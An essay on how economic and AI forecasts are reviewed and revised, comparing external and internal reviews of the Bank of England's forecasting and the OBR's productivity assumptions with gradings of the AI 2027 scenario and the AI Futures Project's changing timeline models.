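The non-executive directors on the Bank's governing board, the Court, have a legal duty to oversee how the Monetary Policy Committee works. The Court invited the Australian economist Adrian Pagan to review the Bank's forecasting in 2001, David Stockton, a former research director at the US Federal Reserve, in 2012, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, in 2023. In 2014 it asked the Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), a unit inside the Bank, to do the review instead. The Bank's staff wrote the 2026 evaluation in response to one of Bernanke's recommendations.

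| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Remit | Main finding | Outside the remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan, 2003 | The Court, after a House of Lords committee called for an audit | Whether the staff's models and forecasts were "state of the art" | The main model needed replacing, but adjustments made up for its faults | The Committee's procedures and presentation |
| Stockton, 2012 | The Court | The Committee's forecasting capability | Growth forecasts were persistently too high and inflation forecasts too low | Emergency lending and bank liquidity, which two parallel reviews covered |
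| IEO, 2015 | The Court | A better basis for directors to judge the forecasts | Many forecasts did well, but unemployment did worst | Interest rate decisions |
| Bernanke, 2024 | The Court | Forecasting in times of large shocks and structural change | Accuracy was similar to that of other central banks, but software and models were in poor condition | Past policy decisions |
| Staff, 2026 | The Bank | The accuracy, bias and efficiency of four forecasts, and the causes of recent errors | The Bank did at least as well as its rivals, but wage and unemployment forecasts had faults | Policy decisions and estimates of the economy's potential supply |

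Pagan spent about two months at the Bank of England and attended its forecasting meetings, according to the *Bank's response to the Pagan report*. In his *Report on modelling and forecasting at the Bank of England* (2003), he concluded that another model could have fitted both the data and the Committee's beliefs about the economy better than the existing one. The Bank agreed, and was already building a replacement. Pagan could not judge the new model because it was unfinished, but his later postscript on it, published by the Bank of England (2005), was broadly positive.

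Pagan's expertise was most useful in a public argument about whether the Bank's forecasts were biased. Sushil Wadhwani, a former member of the Committee, had pointed out that all of the Bank's two-year inflation forecasts had been too high. Pagan asked how often this would happen to a perfect forecaster. He assumed that inflation in each quarter equals inflation in the previous quarter plus an unpredictable surprise, so one surprise affects every later quarter. Under this assumption, the errors of two-year forecasts made one quarter apart have a correlation of about 0.9. He calculated that even a perfect forecaster would make six or more errors of the same sign about 40% of the time.

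The Bank's errors averaged half a percentage point. Suppose a forecaster wrongly expects quarterly inflation to rise by *b* each quarter. The mistake is 5*b* by the fifth quarter, 6*b* by the sixth, and so on, and the annual forecast two years ahead adds up four of these:

5*b* + 6*b* + 7*b* + 8*b* = 26*b*.

A mistake of only 0.02 points a quarter is therefore enough to produce the whole half-point bias. Pagan called such a small bias a tribute to the Bank's staff and Committee. He was right that the run of errors was weak evidence of bad forecasting, but a half-point error two years ahead matters just as much for interest rate decisions when the mistake behind it is tiny.

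Stockton was harsher than Pagan. *Forecast errors*, a 2013 Bank of England speech, quotes Stockton's finding that the Committee's forecasts had become noticeably worse since the financial crisis and were marginally worse than those of outsiders. Pagan had praised the Bank's analysis of its errors as high in quality and adequate in quantity, but according to Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*, Stockton criticised the Committee for lacking systematic, quantitative analysis of them. Both may have been right, because the financial crisis came between their reviews.

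The Bank then began more thorough evaluations, such as its *Understanding the MPC's forecast performance since mid-2010*. Other advice from Stockton had less effect. He suggested that the Committee vote on the forecast, but it never did. The Bank tried publishing alternative forecasts in February and May 2015, but not again until late 2021. Bernanke's *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) repeated Stockton's advice on alternative forecasts and on rewarding staff for expertise, and his complaint that the Bank changed its forecasts too gradually. Stockton had no way to make the Bank keep following his advice. His review was also one of three that the Court had commissioned at the same time, which together gave the Bank 71 recommendations and options to answer (Bank of England, 2013).

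An internal unit can go back and check whether the organisation followed its advice, though it is then partly grading itself. The Bank of England's *Evaluating forecast performance* (2015) describes the IEO's review and its follow-up in 2018. The IEO found that the Bank's forecasts were worst for unemployment, out of 11 variables, and advised the Bank to learn more from rival models and past errors. Three years later, staff were showing the Committee forecasts from new rival models, but had not made those models part of the process that produced the main forecast. Formal meetings between the Committee and outside academics had lapsed for a couple of years. The IEO still counted all its recommendations as implemented, though it could not tell what effect they had had.

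### The Bernanke review

Bernanke had unusually good access to the Bank. He and a research assistant spent three weeks there before its November 2023 interest rate decision, and he had special permission to attend the meetings where the Committee made that decision. They also held about 60 interviews. IEO staff gathered data and led case studies for them, so the review combined an outsider's judgement with an internal unit's knowledge of the files.

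Bernanke compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks. The comparison included the RMSEs of inflation forecasts one year ahead. He left out the Federal Reserve because it publishes too few comparable forecasts.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Q1 2020–Q1 2021 | Q2 2021–Q3 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
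| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

The outside forecasters are the fairest comparison because they were predicting the same inflation rate. Their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. The Bank's worst result was for economic growth in the first year of the pandemic, when its RMSE was 12.95 points, against 4.4 to 7.2 for the other central banks. But the outside forecasters' RMSE was 12.85, so the British economy had been harder to predict than the others.

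Bernanke concluded that there was little basis for singling out the Bank. But the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that all the forecasters shared, and he accepted that any faults in their methods belonged to central banking in general. Pagan had sat on the board of Australia's central bank, and Stockton and Bernanke had both worked at the Federal Reserve. Their experience let them understand the Bank's methods in weeks, but it also tied them to the profession whose shared assumptions might have been at fault.

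Bernanke was much more critical of the Bank's software and models than of its record. Staff had trouble with simple tasks such as finding a data series or drawing a graph, and they often copied results between models by hand. COMPASS, the main model, assumed that people always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run, and it predicted too quick a return to normal for the economy. Staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rates. They relied on other models and on judgement, and judgements from earlier forecasts carried over into new ones. Producing the next forecast took so much effort that they had little time to find out why the previous ones had failed.

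Only someone who could watch the staff at work could have learned this, because the published forecasts were about average in accuracy and gave an outside critic no way to detect it.

Bernanke made 12 recommendations:

| No. | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finish modernising the software for handling data |
| 2 | Give more staff time to maintaining and developing models |
| 3 | Replace COMPASS or thoroughly revise it |
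| 4 | Model inflation expectations, wages, energy, finance and supply more realistically |
| 5 | Have staff identify significant errors and their sources |
| 6 | Reward staff for building up expertise in one area |
| 7 | Give the Committee alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast |
| 8 | Publish some of those scenarios |
| 9 | Give the main forecast less prominence, and warn the public when its assumptions differ from the Committee's views |
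| 10 | Shorten the economic discussion in the summary of each decision |
| 11 | Stop publishing fan charts, which show the probability of different outcomes as widening bands around the forecast |
| 12 | Improve the software and models first, and change policymaking and communication cautiously |

The fifth recommendation led to the 2026 evaluation. Staff usually started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes, a habit Bernanke called incrementalism. He thought that this, along with repeated manual adjustments, could hide a failing model. He therefore wanted staff to focus on errors not explained by wrong conditioning assumptions, and on variables whose forecasts always depended more on judgement than on models. Staff and the Committee would meet routinely to decide whether the errors justified a definite change to a model or assumption.

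The Bank already published an account of its errors about once a year. Its internal staff reports from 2015, which it released in 2024, were more detailed and quantitative than the public versions, so self-review may be more thorough in private than in print. Bernanke's main addition was to link explaining an error to deciding what to do about it.

He also suggested that the results could test for groupthink. If unpredictable events such as jumps in energy prices caused most of the errors, groupthink was probably not a problem. If the Bank kept failing to correct its models or judgements, it might need to hear more from people who disagreed with it. But the staff classify most of the errors themselves, and people who share a blind spot could sincerely classify their own mistake as an unpredictable shock. The test therefore works only if someone else checks the classification.

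### What the critics wanted

*The Bernanke Review*, a King's College London collection compiled by Aikman and Barwell, contains 28 responses from economists, many of whom had served on the Committee or the Bank's staff. Several asked how the Bank's managers had let its models get into such poor condition. Bernanke had blamed the demands of producing a forecast every quarter, but had not examined who chose those priorities. Some contributors, including Robert Wood, wanted Parliament to scrutinise the Bank more closely.

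Many contributors also regretted that Bernanke had not formally recommended that the Committee publish its own forecast of interest rates, as the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do. The Bank's reliance on investors' expectations had caused trouble in November 2022, when the Bank forecast a long recession largely because investors expected higher rates than the Committee probably did.

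Bernanke left for later the question of whether the Committee should publish its own interest rate forecast, because the change would be consequential. Members' individual forecasts might not produce a collective view, and the Committee sometimes prefers to give no guidance. In the collection, Jagjit Chadha called the omission odd, and Coroneo argued for publication. Pagan, writing two decades after his own review, warned that people in Australia had assumed rates would follow the central bank's suggested path. Publication would make reviews easier, because the Committee would be responsible for its interest rate assumption and reviewers could judge it like any other forecast.

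A broader complaint was that nobody had judged the Committee's decisions. The terms of reference called for a forward-looking review, not a review of past policy. While Bernanke was still working on it, the economics consultancy Cebr objected to the emphasis on models and processes in *Bank of England review into forecast failings must focus on the people* (2023). An unnamed distinguished economist told Aikman and Barwell that the presentation of forecasts had not caused the inflation, and that the Committee's judgements about the economy and bond purchases would have driven policy however the forecasts were presented.

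Bernanke compared the seven central banks' interest rates. With hindsight, all had been slow to raise them, though the Bank of England had started earlier than most. He said he was not using the comparison to judge policy. The 2026 staff report does not judge policy either. In its foreword, the Bank of England's chief economist, Huw Pill, argues that people should judge the Committee by whether it meets the inflation target, and that forecasts are only a means to that end. Pill is also a member of the Committee, so he was introducing a review of forecasts he had helped to make.

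Reviewers can reasonably judge forecasts and policy separately, since a good forecast can precede a bad decision. But several people asked Bernanke whether the Committee used its forecast to justify decisions as much as to inform them. If it did, a reviewer who ignores the decisions may blame a model for a number the Committee chose for another reason.

Aikman's objection to dropping the fan charts matters to anyone who later reviews the forecasts. A fan chart gives probabilities, so reviewers can check whether outcomes fell inside each band as often as the Bank said they would. He could not see how they would do this with scenarios, which usually have no probabilities. Bernanke had already argued that the Committee's adjustments to the charts had little basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. He proposed publishing the record of past errors instead. That record shows how large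 the Bank's errors usually are, but not whether it expected larger or smaller errors this time, and a reviewer can't identify a miss without knowing that.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. Its plans included evaluating errors better and setting up a process to make sure the results improved its models. In 2026 its forecasts still took the path of interest rates from financial markets, but the Bank had gone some way towards the staff-owned forecast that many contributors wanted. The published forecast used to represent the Committee's "best collective judgement". Now staff propose the forecast, and a majority of the Committee has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. If the Bank keeps the staff's original proposals, later reviewers can check whether the Committee's changes made the forecasts more accurate.

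### Three verdicts on *AI 2027*

AI forecasters have no body like the Court with a duty to commission reviews, so a forecast is reviewed only if someone chooses to do it. *AI 2027* has been reviewed several times. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, estimating that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

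An online tracker created by someone unaffiliated with the authors follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The creator counted the first three groups together as 27 out of 53, or 51%, and considered this broadly in line with the authors' 65%.

The two figures measure different things, however. One is a speed and the other is a share of predictions. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted pace, a strict grader could mark every prediction as behind and a lenient one could mark them all as on track. The tracker's share also depends heavily on which predictions count:

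| Predictions counted | Confirmed, ahead or on track |
|---|---|
| All 53 | 51% |
| Without those not yet testable | 61% |
| Also without those "emerging" | 87% |

The creator chose the least flattering of these figures, but the "emerging" category makes it hard for a prediction to fail. He writes that most predictions about AI's capabilities are running behind, yet only four of the 53 have that rating. Either few of the 53 are about capabilities, or some of the slow ones are in another category. He also calibrates his ratings against the authors' own grading where possible, so any agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

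FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who helped write the scenario's original timeline forecast. They expected superhuman coders later than the main authors did, and their median forecast was 2032. Published a year after the scenario, the retrospective describes many of its predictions as "scarily close" to reality. It gives no score because its author thought it hard to measure how many details of a story were right.

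The retrospective mostly quotes the scenario and describes similar events. For example, in the scenario, the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with the leading AI company. FutureSearch cites the $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. But in February 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its AI. The author acknowledges that OpenAI's relationship with the government fits the scenario better. Apart from China's small role so far, the retrospective includes little about predictions that failed, so readers can't tell whether the parallels are typical.

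The passage a reviewer chooses for comparison can even change whether an event looks early or late. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws. FutureSearch compares this with a passage set in late 2025, in which an AI called Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. By that comparison the event came a few months late, though "good hacker" is vague enough that an earlier model might have qualified on time. The tracker's creator compares it with the abilities of Agent-2 in early 2027 and counts it as about a year early.

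These differences explain most of the gap between the verdicts. The authors' 65% comes from measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and computing power. The other two reviewers gave more weight to security and political events, which are harder to date and easier to match to the scenario. They could all be right if AI was progressing more slowly than in the scenario but its hacking skills and conflicts with government arrived early.

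### What reviewers stand to gain

*AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it, and their reputations are at stake in the grades. They published some bad results, including progress at only 0.66 times the pace on their flawed graph. But people grading their own predictions have the most freedom where the wording was vague, since they naturally remember the meaning they now think they intended, and the team was most positive about its qualitative predictions. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, one reader complained that the team had never defined "frequently". The reader had taken it to mean that a company would retrain its model every day or week, which had not happened.

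Outside reviewers have motives too. The tracker's creator says he wants to create urgency about AI safety, and a scenario that is coming true does that better than one that is failing. He also publishes the evidence against each rating and asks readers to tell him which ratings are too generous. FutureSearch had the opposite interest, since its forecasters had publicly expected slower progress. Its concession that the scenario was doing well is therefore more persuasive than the same statement from the scenario's own writers. It moved its own median by only one year, to 2031, and still considered the scenario's date of March 2027 unlikely.

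Money can influence how people explain a miss as well as how they grade it. Bank staff who want better software have a reason to blame their errors on the old software, while their managers have a reason to blame shocks that more spending could not have prevented. Bernanke, who saw the software himself, found some support for both explanations. An AI forecasting group that depends on donors or clients has a similar reason to prefer explanations that justify more forecasting.

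Even an impartial grader can produce a misleading score. The grader behind a two-year scorecard of another AI forecast, *Situational Awareness*, points out that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard gives them too much weight and neglects strategic claims that may matter more. He also admits that reasonable people could draw the line between "on track" and "open" differently. To measure how much that line matters, forecasters can have two people grade the same predictions separately, using categories they agreed on beforehand, and publish both sets of grades.

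## What forecasters changed in their models after reviews

Grading a forecast does nothing for the next one unless the forecasters change how they make it. We can write a forecast as

*ŷ* = *f*(*a*; θ),

where *a* stands for the inputs the forecaster assumes, θ for the numbers inside the model, and *f* for its structure, meaning which things affect which. After a miss, forecasters can change a parameter in θ, such as the share of a cost increase that reaches consumers. They can add or rebuild a mechanism in *f*, or change the input rule by which they choose *a*. They can also keep the forecast and change how they present the uncertainty around it.

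Adjusting a parameter is usually the easiest of these changes. But if the model lacks an important link, no adjustment to its existing parameters will reliably make up for it.

### The Bank of England

| Finding or advice | Change | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming that gas prices would stay high clashed with the government's cap on energy bills | Return to futures prices | Input rule | November 2022 |
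| Energy prices caused about half of the peak inflation error, and reduced output less than expected | More detailed treatment of energy in COMPASS | Mechanism | February 2025 |
| Interest rates affected output sooner than expected, and by less at the peak | Faster effects in the toolkit for comparing interest rate policies | Parameter | 2025 |
| Bernanke advised giving the main forecast less prominence | Regular scenarios, and a forecast relabelled as a "reasonable baseline" | Uncertainty | 2025 |
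| Staff misjudged the export prices of Britain's trading partners | New model of export prices | Mechanism | By January 2026 |
| Supply problems increasingly drove the economy | Assessments of supply more than once a year | Input rule | By January 2026 |

The Bank of England made all these changes before it published its evaluation in January 2026. Staff had noticed some of the problems while forecasting, and Bernanke had pointed out others in 2024. The evaluation gives evidence for the changes but did not cause most of them.

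The revised estimate of how interest rates affect the economy is the model change most clearly linked to a measured error. From August 2021, GDP growth was on average about half a percentage point higher than forecast at one, two and three years ahead. This bias led staff to re-examine how quickly higher interest rates slow the economy, and they concluded that the effect had come sooner than in the past and had been smaller at its peak. One likely reason for the change is that households had built up easily accessible savings during the pandemic, which may have made their spending more sensitive to interest rates. But this evidence comes from a single round of rate rises after an unusual event. If the savings explain the faster effect, it may not last, and the new parameter could be wrong for the next round of rate rises.

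The Bank changed its energy assumption for a different reason. In August 2022 its main forecast assumed that gas prices would stay very high, while a scenario showed them falling as futures markets implied. The government then capped household energy bills using the futures path, so keeping the old assumption would have made the Bank's forecast inconsistent. Actual prices later fell even faster than futures markets had implied. That episode favours using futures prices, but the Bank had done so until 2019 and then stopped. To choose between the two rules on accuracy, a reviewer would compare them over many past forecasts.

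The Bank took longer to rebuild a mechanism in its model. In August and November 2022 it forecast a prolonged fall in GDP that did not happen. Falling energy prices and government support for incomes were part of the reason, but staff also decided that their models had exaggerated the damage from expensive energy, partly because households and companies had become better at using less of it. The Bank first used the new version of COMPASS in its forecast in February 2025, more than two years later. The change also affects the inflation forecast, because if expensive energy reduces demand by less, the economy has less spare capacity and prices come under more upward pressure.

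COMPASS is still linear, so the Bank has built separate models of how companies behave when inflation is high. Staff can use these models for scenarios or to adjust the main forecast.

### The Bank's unfinished work on wages and unemployment

The evaluation found the clearest faults in the Bank of England's forecasts of wages and unemployment, where the Bank has changed least. The IEO had already warned in 2015 that the unemployment forecasts were persistently too high. The Bank lists the labour market, the links between wages and prices, and inflation expectations as priorities for future models, but gives no dates or designs.

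A second model derives the unemployment forecast from COMPASS's results using simple accounting and statistical relationships, while a separate group of models informs the wage forecast. Improving COMPASS may therefore leave the unemployment forecast with much the same faults.

In the meantime, the Committee adjusts the inflation forecast by judgement. Since August 2023 it has assumed that second-round effects will take longer to fade than they took to build up, and in its November 2025 forecast it assumed that they will disappear by the end of 2027. Staff check the size of the adjustment against the British version of the Bernanke–Blanchard model. The adjustment was quick to make and will be easy to remove, but it applies to only one episode, so the Committee will have to estimate second-round effects again after the next large shock.

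The Bank has a reasonable case for not rushing to correct its unemployment forecasts. For years unemployment was lower than it expected, but since late 2024 it has been higher. If staff had subtracted the old bias from every forecast, their recent errors would have been larger. They need to know why the earlier forecasts were too high, and small samples in the official labour survey have made that harder to find out.

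The Bank may also resume predicting how statisticians will revise their early estimates of GDP, a method it once abandoned. It says this may be useful again if the large upward revisions since the pandemic prove to be part of a pattern.

### Britain's productivity forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the British government's budgets, took many years to correct one parameter, its assumption about medium-term productivity growth (the yearly rise in output per hour worked). According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), productivity grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, but by only 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024.

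One way to read the OBR's assumptions is as a weighted average of growth before and after the financial crisis:

assumed growth = *w* × 2.1 + (1 − *w*) × 0.6,

where *w* is the weight on the earlier period.

| Forecast | Assumed growth (%) | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | about 2.2 | about 100% |
| November 2017 | 1.2 | 40% |
| March 2025 | 1.3 | 47% |
| November 2025 | 1.0 | 27% |

The weights are only an illustration, but the OBR reasoned similarly. Until November 2025, it assumed that growth in total factor productivity (the part of productivity that extra equipment does not explain) would return to halfway between its averages before and after the crisis.

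In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, published in March 2025, the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* dates the largest single cut to November 2017, when the OBR began to give more weight to growth since the crisis. The foundation puts that cut at 0.6 percentage points and the OBR at 0.5.

Earlier in 2017, the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* had explained that it calls the gaps between forecasts and outturns "differences" rather than "errors" because many of them were impossible to avoid. That reason is fair for any one year, but much less convincing when the gaps run in the same direction for a decade.

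The OBR still expected productivity growth to recover after it cut its forecast in 2017. For its long-term projections, the OBR (2018) assumed that growth would rise again to 2.0% a year from 2030–31. Reviewers would have had to wait more than a decade to test that assumption against actual data.

*The Missing Link*, a paper from the British economic research institute NIESR, attributes the errors largely to the habit of expecting growth to return to its average instead of analysing what was happening to productivity. Most other forecasters had also been too optimistic. The OBR had some grounds for its optimism. Productivity had rebounded after earlier shocks, and the first official figures after the pandemic seemed to show its growth rising towards the assumed rate. Later figures removed most of that evidence.

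Random variation also makes small errors in this parameter very hard to detect. Suppose productivity growth varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of an average over *n* years is then 1.5/√*n*. If a forecaster assumes 2.1% and the true rate is 0.6%, the gap reaches two standard errors after four years. If the assumption is 1.3% and the true rate is 1.0%, that takes 100 years. The OBR could therefore have rejected its original assumption quite early, but it had to rely on judgement for the latest cut, from 1.3% to 1.0%, because the data could not have shown that the cut was needed.

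The OBR made that judgement in a review of the economy's supply side in the summer of 2025, before the pressure of the full forecast began. It pointed to stagnant trade, weaker growth in finance and manufacturing, and an ageing population that needs more health and social care, where productivity is lower. But it expected AI to add about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth within five years, without which the new assumption would be about 0.8%.

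The BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) reports that the change on its own could have reduced government revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30. A government might well prefer such a change to come later, though the OBR says that ministers and officials did not pressure it to alter its conclusions.

The OBR also published scenarios in which productivity grows by 0.5% or 1.5% a year. The lower rate is roughly in line with growth since 2010. The OBR's new central forecast is lower than before but still assumes a recovery, and it remains at the top of the range of outside forecasts.

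### The New York Fed and the Riksbank

Leaving a mechanism out of a model can cause a much larger error than getting a parameter wrong. In November 2007, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York expected the American economy to grow by 2.6% during 2008, but it shrank by 3.3%. In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Simon Potter (2011), one of the bank's economists, blamed the miss on a misunderstanding of the housing boom, too little analysis of new kinds of mortgage lending, and too little attention to how financial trouble and a weak economy make each other worse.

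The New York Fed's economists later used a model that includes such financial effects. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2015) found that this model would have predicted the sharp fall in output once it had data on the financial stress of late 2008. The crisis was obvious by then, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the model would have given a warning in 2007.

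Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, changed how it chooses the interest rate assumed in its forecasts. It once assumed a constant rate, and later the rate investors expected. Since February 2007 it has published its own forecast of the rate. In February 2022 it expected to start raising the rate in the second half of 2024, but it started in April 2022, and by September 2023 the rate was 4%. Because the Riksbank had made the forecast itself, it could not blame the error on investors' expectations.

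### A new model of AI progress

Forecasters of AGI cannot wait for the final outcome before they revise their models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027* after only eight months. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, one version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The group divides the difference of about five years as follows:

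| Change | Kind | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grew more slowly than the old parameters predicted | Parameter | 0.6 years |
| Other new parameter estimates | Parameter | about 0.4 years |
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | Mechanism | about 2 years |
| Computing power limits the number of experiments | Mechanism | about 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | Input | about 1 year |

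The largest change corrected an assumption that the group had not realised it was making. A simplified equation for software research is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R* / *S*^β,

where *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort, *k* is a constant and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. The old model in effect set β to zero. If AI doubled research effort, software would then improve twice as fast for ever. If β is above zero, progress doubles at first, but the extra speed fades as the remaining ideas become harder to find.

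The old model also had AI speeding up research too much and too early. The group attributes half of this to a bug in how it estimated the stages between present AI and a superhuman coder, and half to an optimistic choice of method.

Only the first row of the table comes from comparing a forecast with an actual result, and even that comparison is uncertain. It uses the time horizon at 80% success, which the group notes leaves out the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success. The group's later grading also found 80% horizons almost exactly on pace with a similar path from the old model. Most of the five-year delay came from correcting faults in the reasoning about later years, so it would have been justified even if every prediction for 2025 had come true.

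### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The median dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The dates in the last row of this table are the January dates minus the shift of about 1.5 years that the group reported.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
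| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave a date of late 2029 after talking to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. That month, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. Progress did speed up, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but it was slower than those arguments had suggested it might be.

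At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo still felt that coding would be automated within five years. He accepted a later date largely because he trusted the new model more than his intuition.

New measurements soon reversed part of the move. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. METR had updated its tasks and tested new models, and the time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, which would shorten ten doublings by 15 months.

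Kokotajlo also changed a parameter that nobody can measure yet. He had assumed that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months if each doubling takes four months. It is much harder to review than the new doubling time, though it may be sensible.

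### Uplift, revenue and retraining

The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), addressed this weakness. It says it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or start doubling faster. In December 2025, this choice alone had moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034.

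The authors therefore added two other ways to estimate when AI would automate coding. They prefer coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI does not speed up programmers at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. In the simplest version, the wait is

*T* = *D* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)],

where *U*₀ is present uplift, *U*₁ is the uplift of an automated coder and *D* is the time the excess takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for present uplift, 20 for an automated coder and five months for the doubling time. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

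The forecast date depends heavily on present uplift, which is difficult to measure. METR's second experiment suggested a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would give a date in spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would give autumn 2027. The new method replaces a guess about the endpoint with a disputed measurement of the starting point. The measurement should be easier to improve, since researchers can run better studies of present uplift.

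In the other new method, the group fits a curve relating a leading AI company's revenue to its models' capability, then guesses how much the company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less directly related to coding, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

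Each author weights the three methods. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain parameters for each method himself. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. Lifland also saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

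The August update also accounted for retraining time. When researchers find a better algorithm, they usually have to train a new AI model before they benefit from it. The earlier forecasting model left out this delay, so it gave too high a chance of extremely rapid progress after AI automates research. The group now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, which also lets the group estimate how limits on computing power would slow AI development.

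### An allowance for unknown errors

Nobody had noticed the retraining time through several versions of the model, which could still contain other errors. Lifland allows for them by adjusting the model's dates. In April 2025, the model gave him December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published a median of 2030. After correcting the model, he thought his own date looked better.

He made a similar adjustment in December 2025, when he moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He did this mainly to allow for unknown errors, but also because AI companies may run short of training data. He moved his 90th percentile, the date by which he was 90% confident an automated coder would exist, from 2062 to 2085.

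Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, adjusted the probabilities instead. In August 2026 the model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60%. Because the model had left out retraining time, he suspected that it was missing other delays too.

Such allowances are sensible, but their size is a guess. The OBR bases the fan chart around its growth forecast on the errors in its past forecasts. In November 2025, those errors implied roughly a one-in-five chance that the British economy would shrink in 2026. AI forecasters can't do the same because they don't have enough past errors on one stable quantity.

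Forecasters also can't be sure whether to move their dates earlier or later to allow for what they may have overlooked. Lifland and Halstead moved theirs later because an overlooked obstacle would cause a delay. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates. This protects against errors in either direction, and the next surprise pointed toward earlier dates.

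In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share of the doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That would put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

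Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and all his coauthors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. The new estimate concerns AI's effect on the speed of AI research, the mechanism that the group had weakened most in its December 2025 model. Kokotajlo and his coauthors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain some errors.

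### Misses, new data and arguments

Few of the AI Futures Project's model changes came from grading an old prediction and finding it wrong. When the group regraded *AI 2027* in August 2026 and put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder by only one month. A missed prediction had a larger effect before the project began. In July 2022 Lifland moved his median for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

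New arguments and corrections mostly made the group's dates later, while new measurements mostly made them earlier. The additional forecasting methods and the retraining time came from arguments about what the model lacked. Forecasters can make such changes before a prediction fails, and it would be foolish to wait for a failure before fixing a visible bug. But the errors people find depend on where they look, and critics who thought *AI 2027* predicted superhuman AI too soon had more reason to look for faults that made its dates too early than too late. Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking for criticism from people who expect AI to arrive sooner than they do, as well as from people who expect it later.

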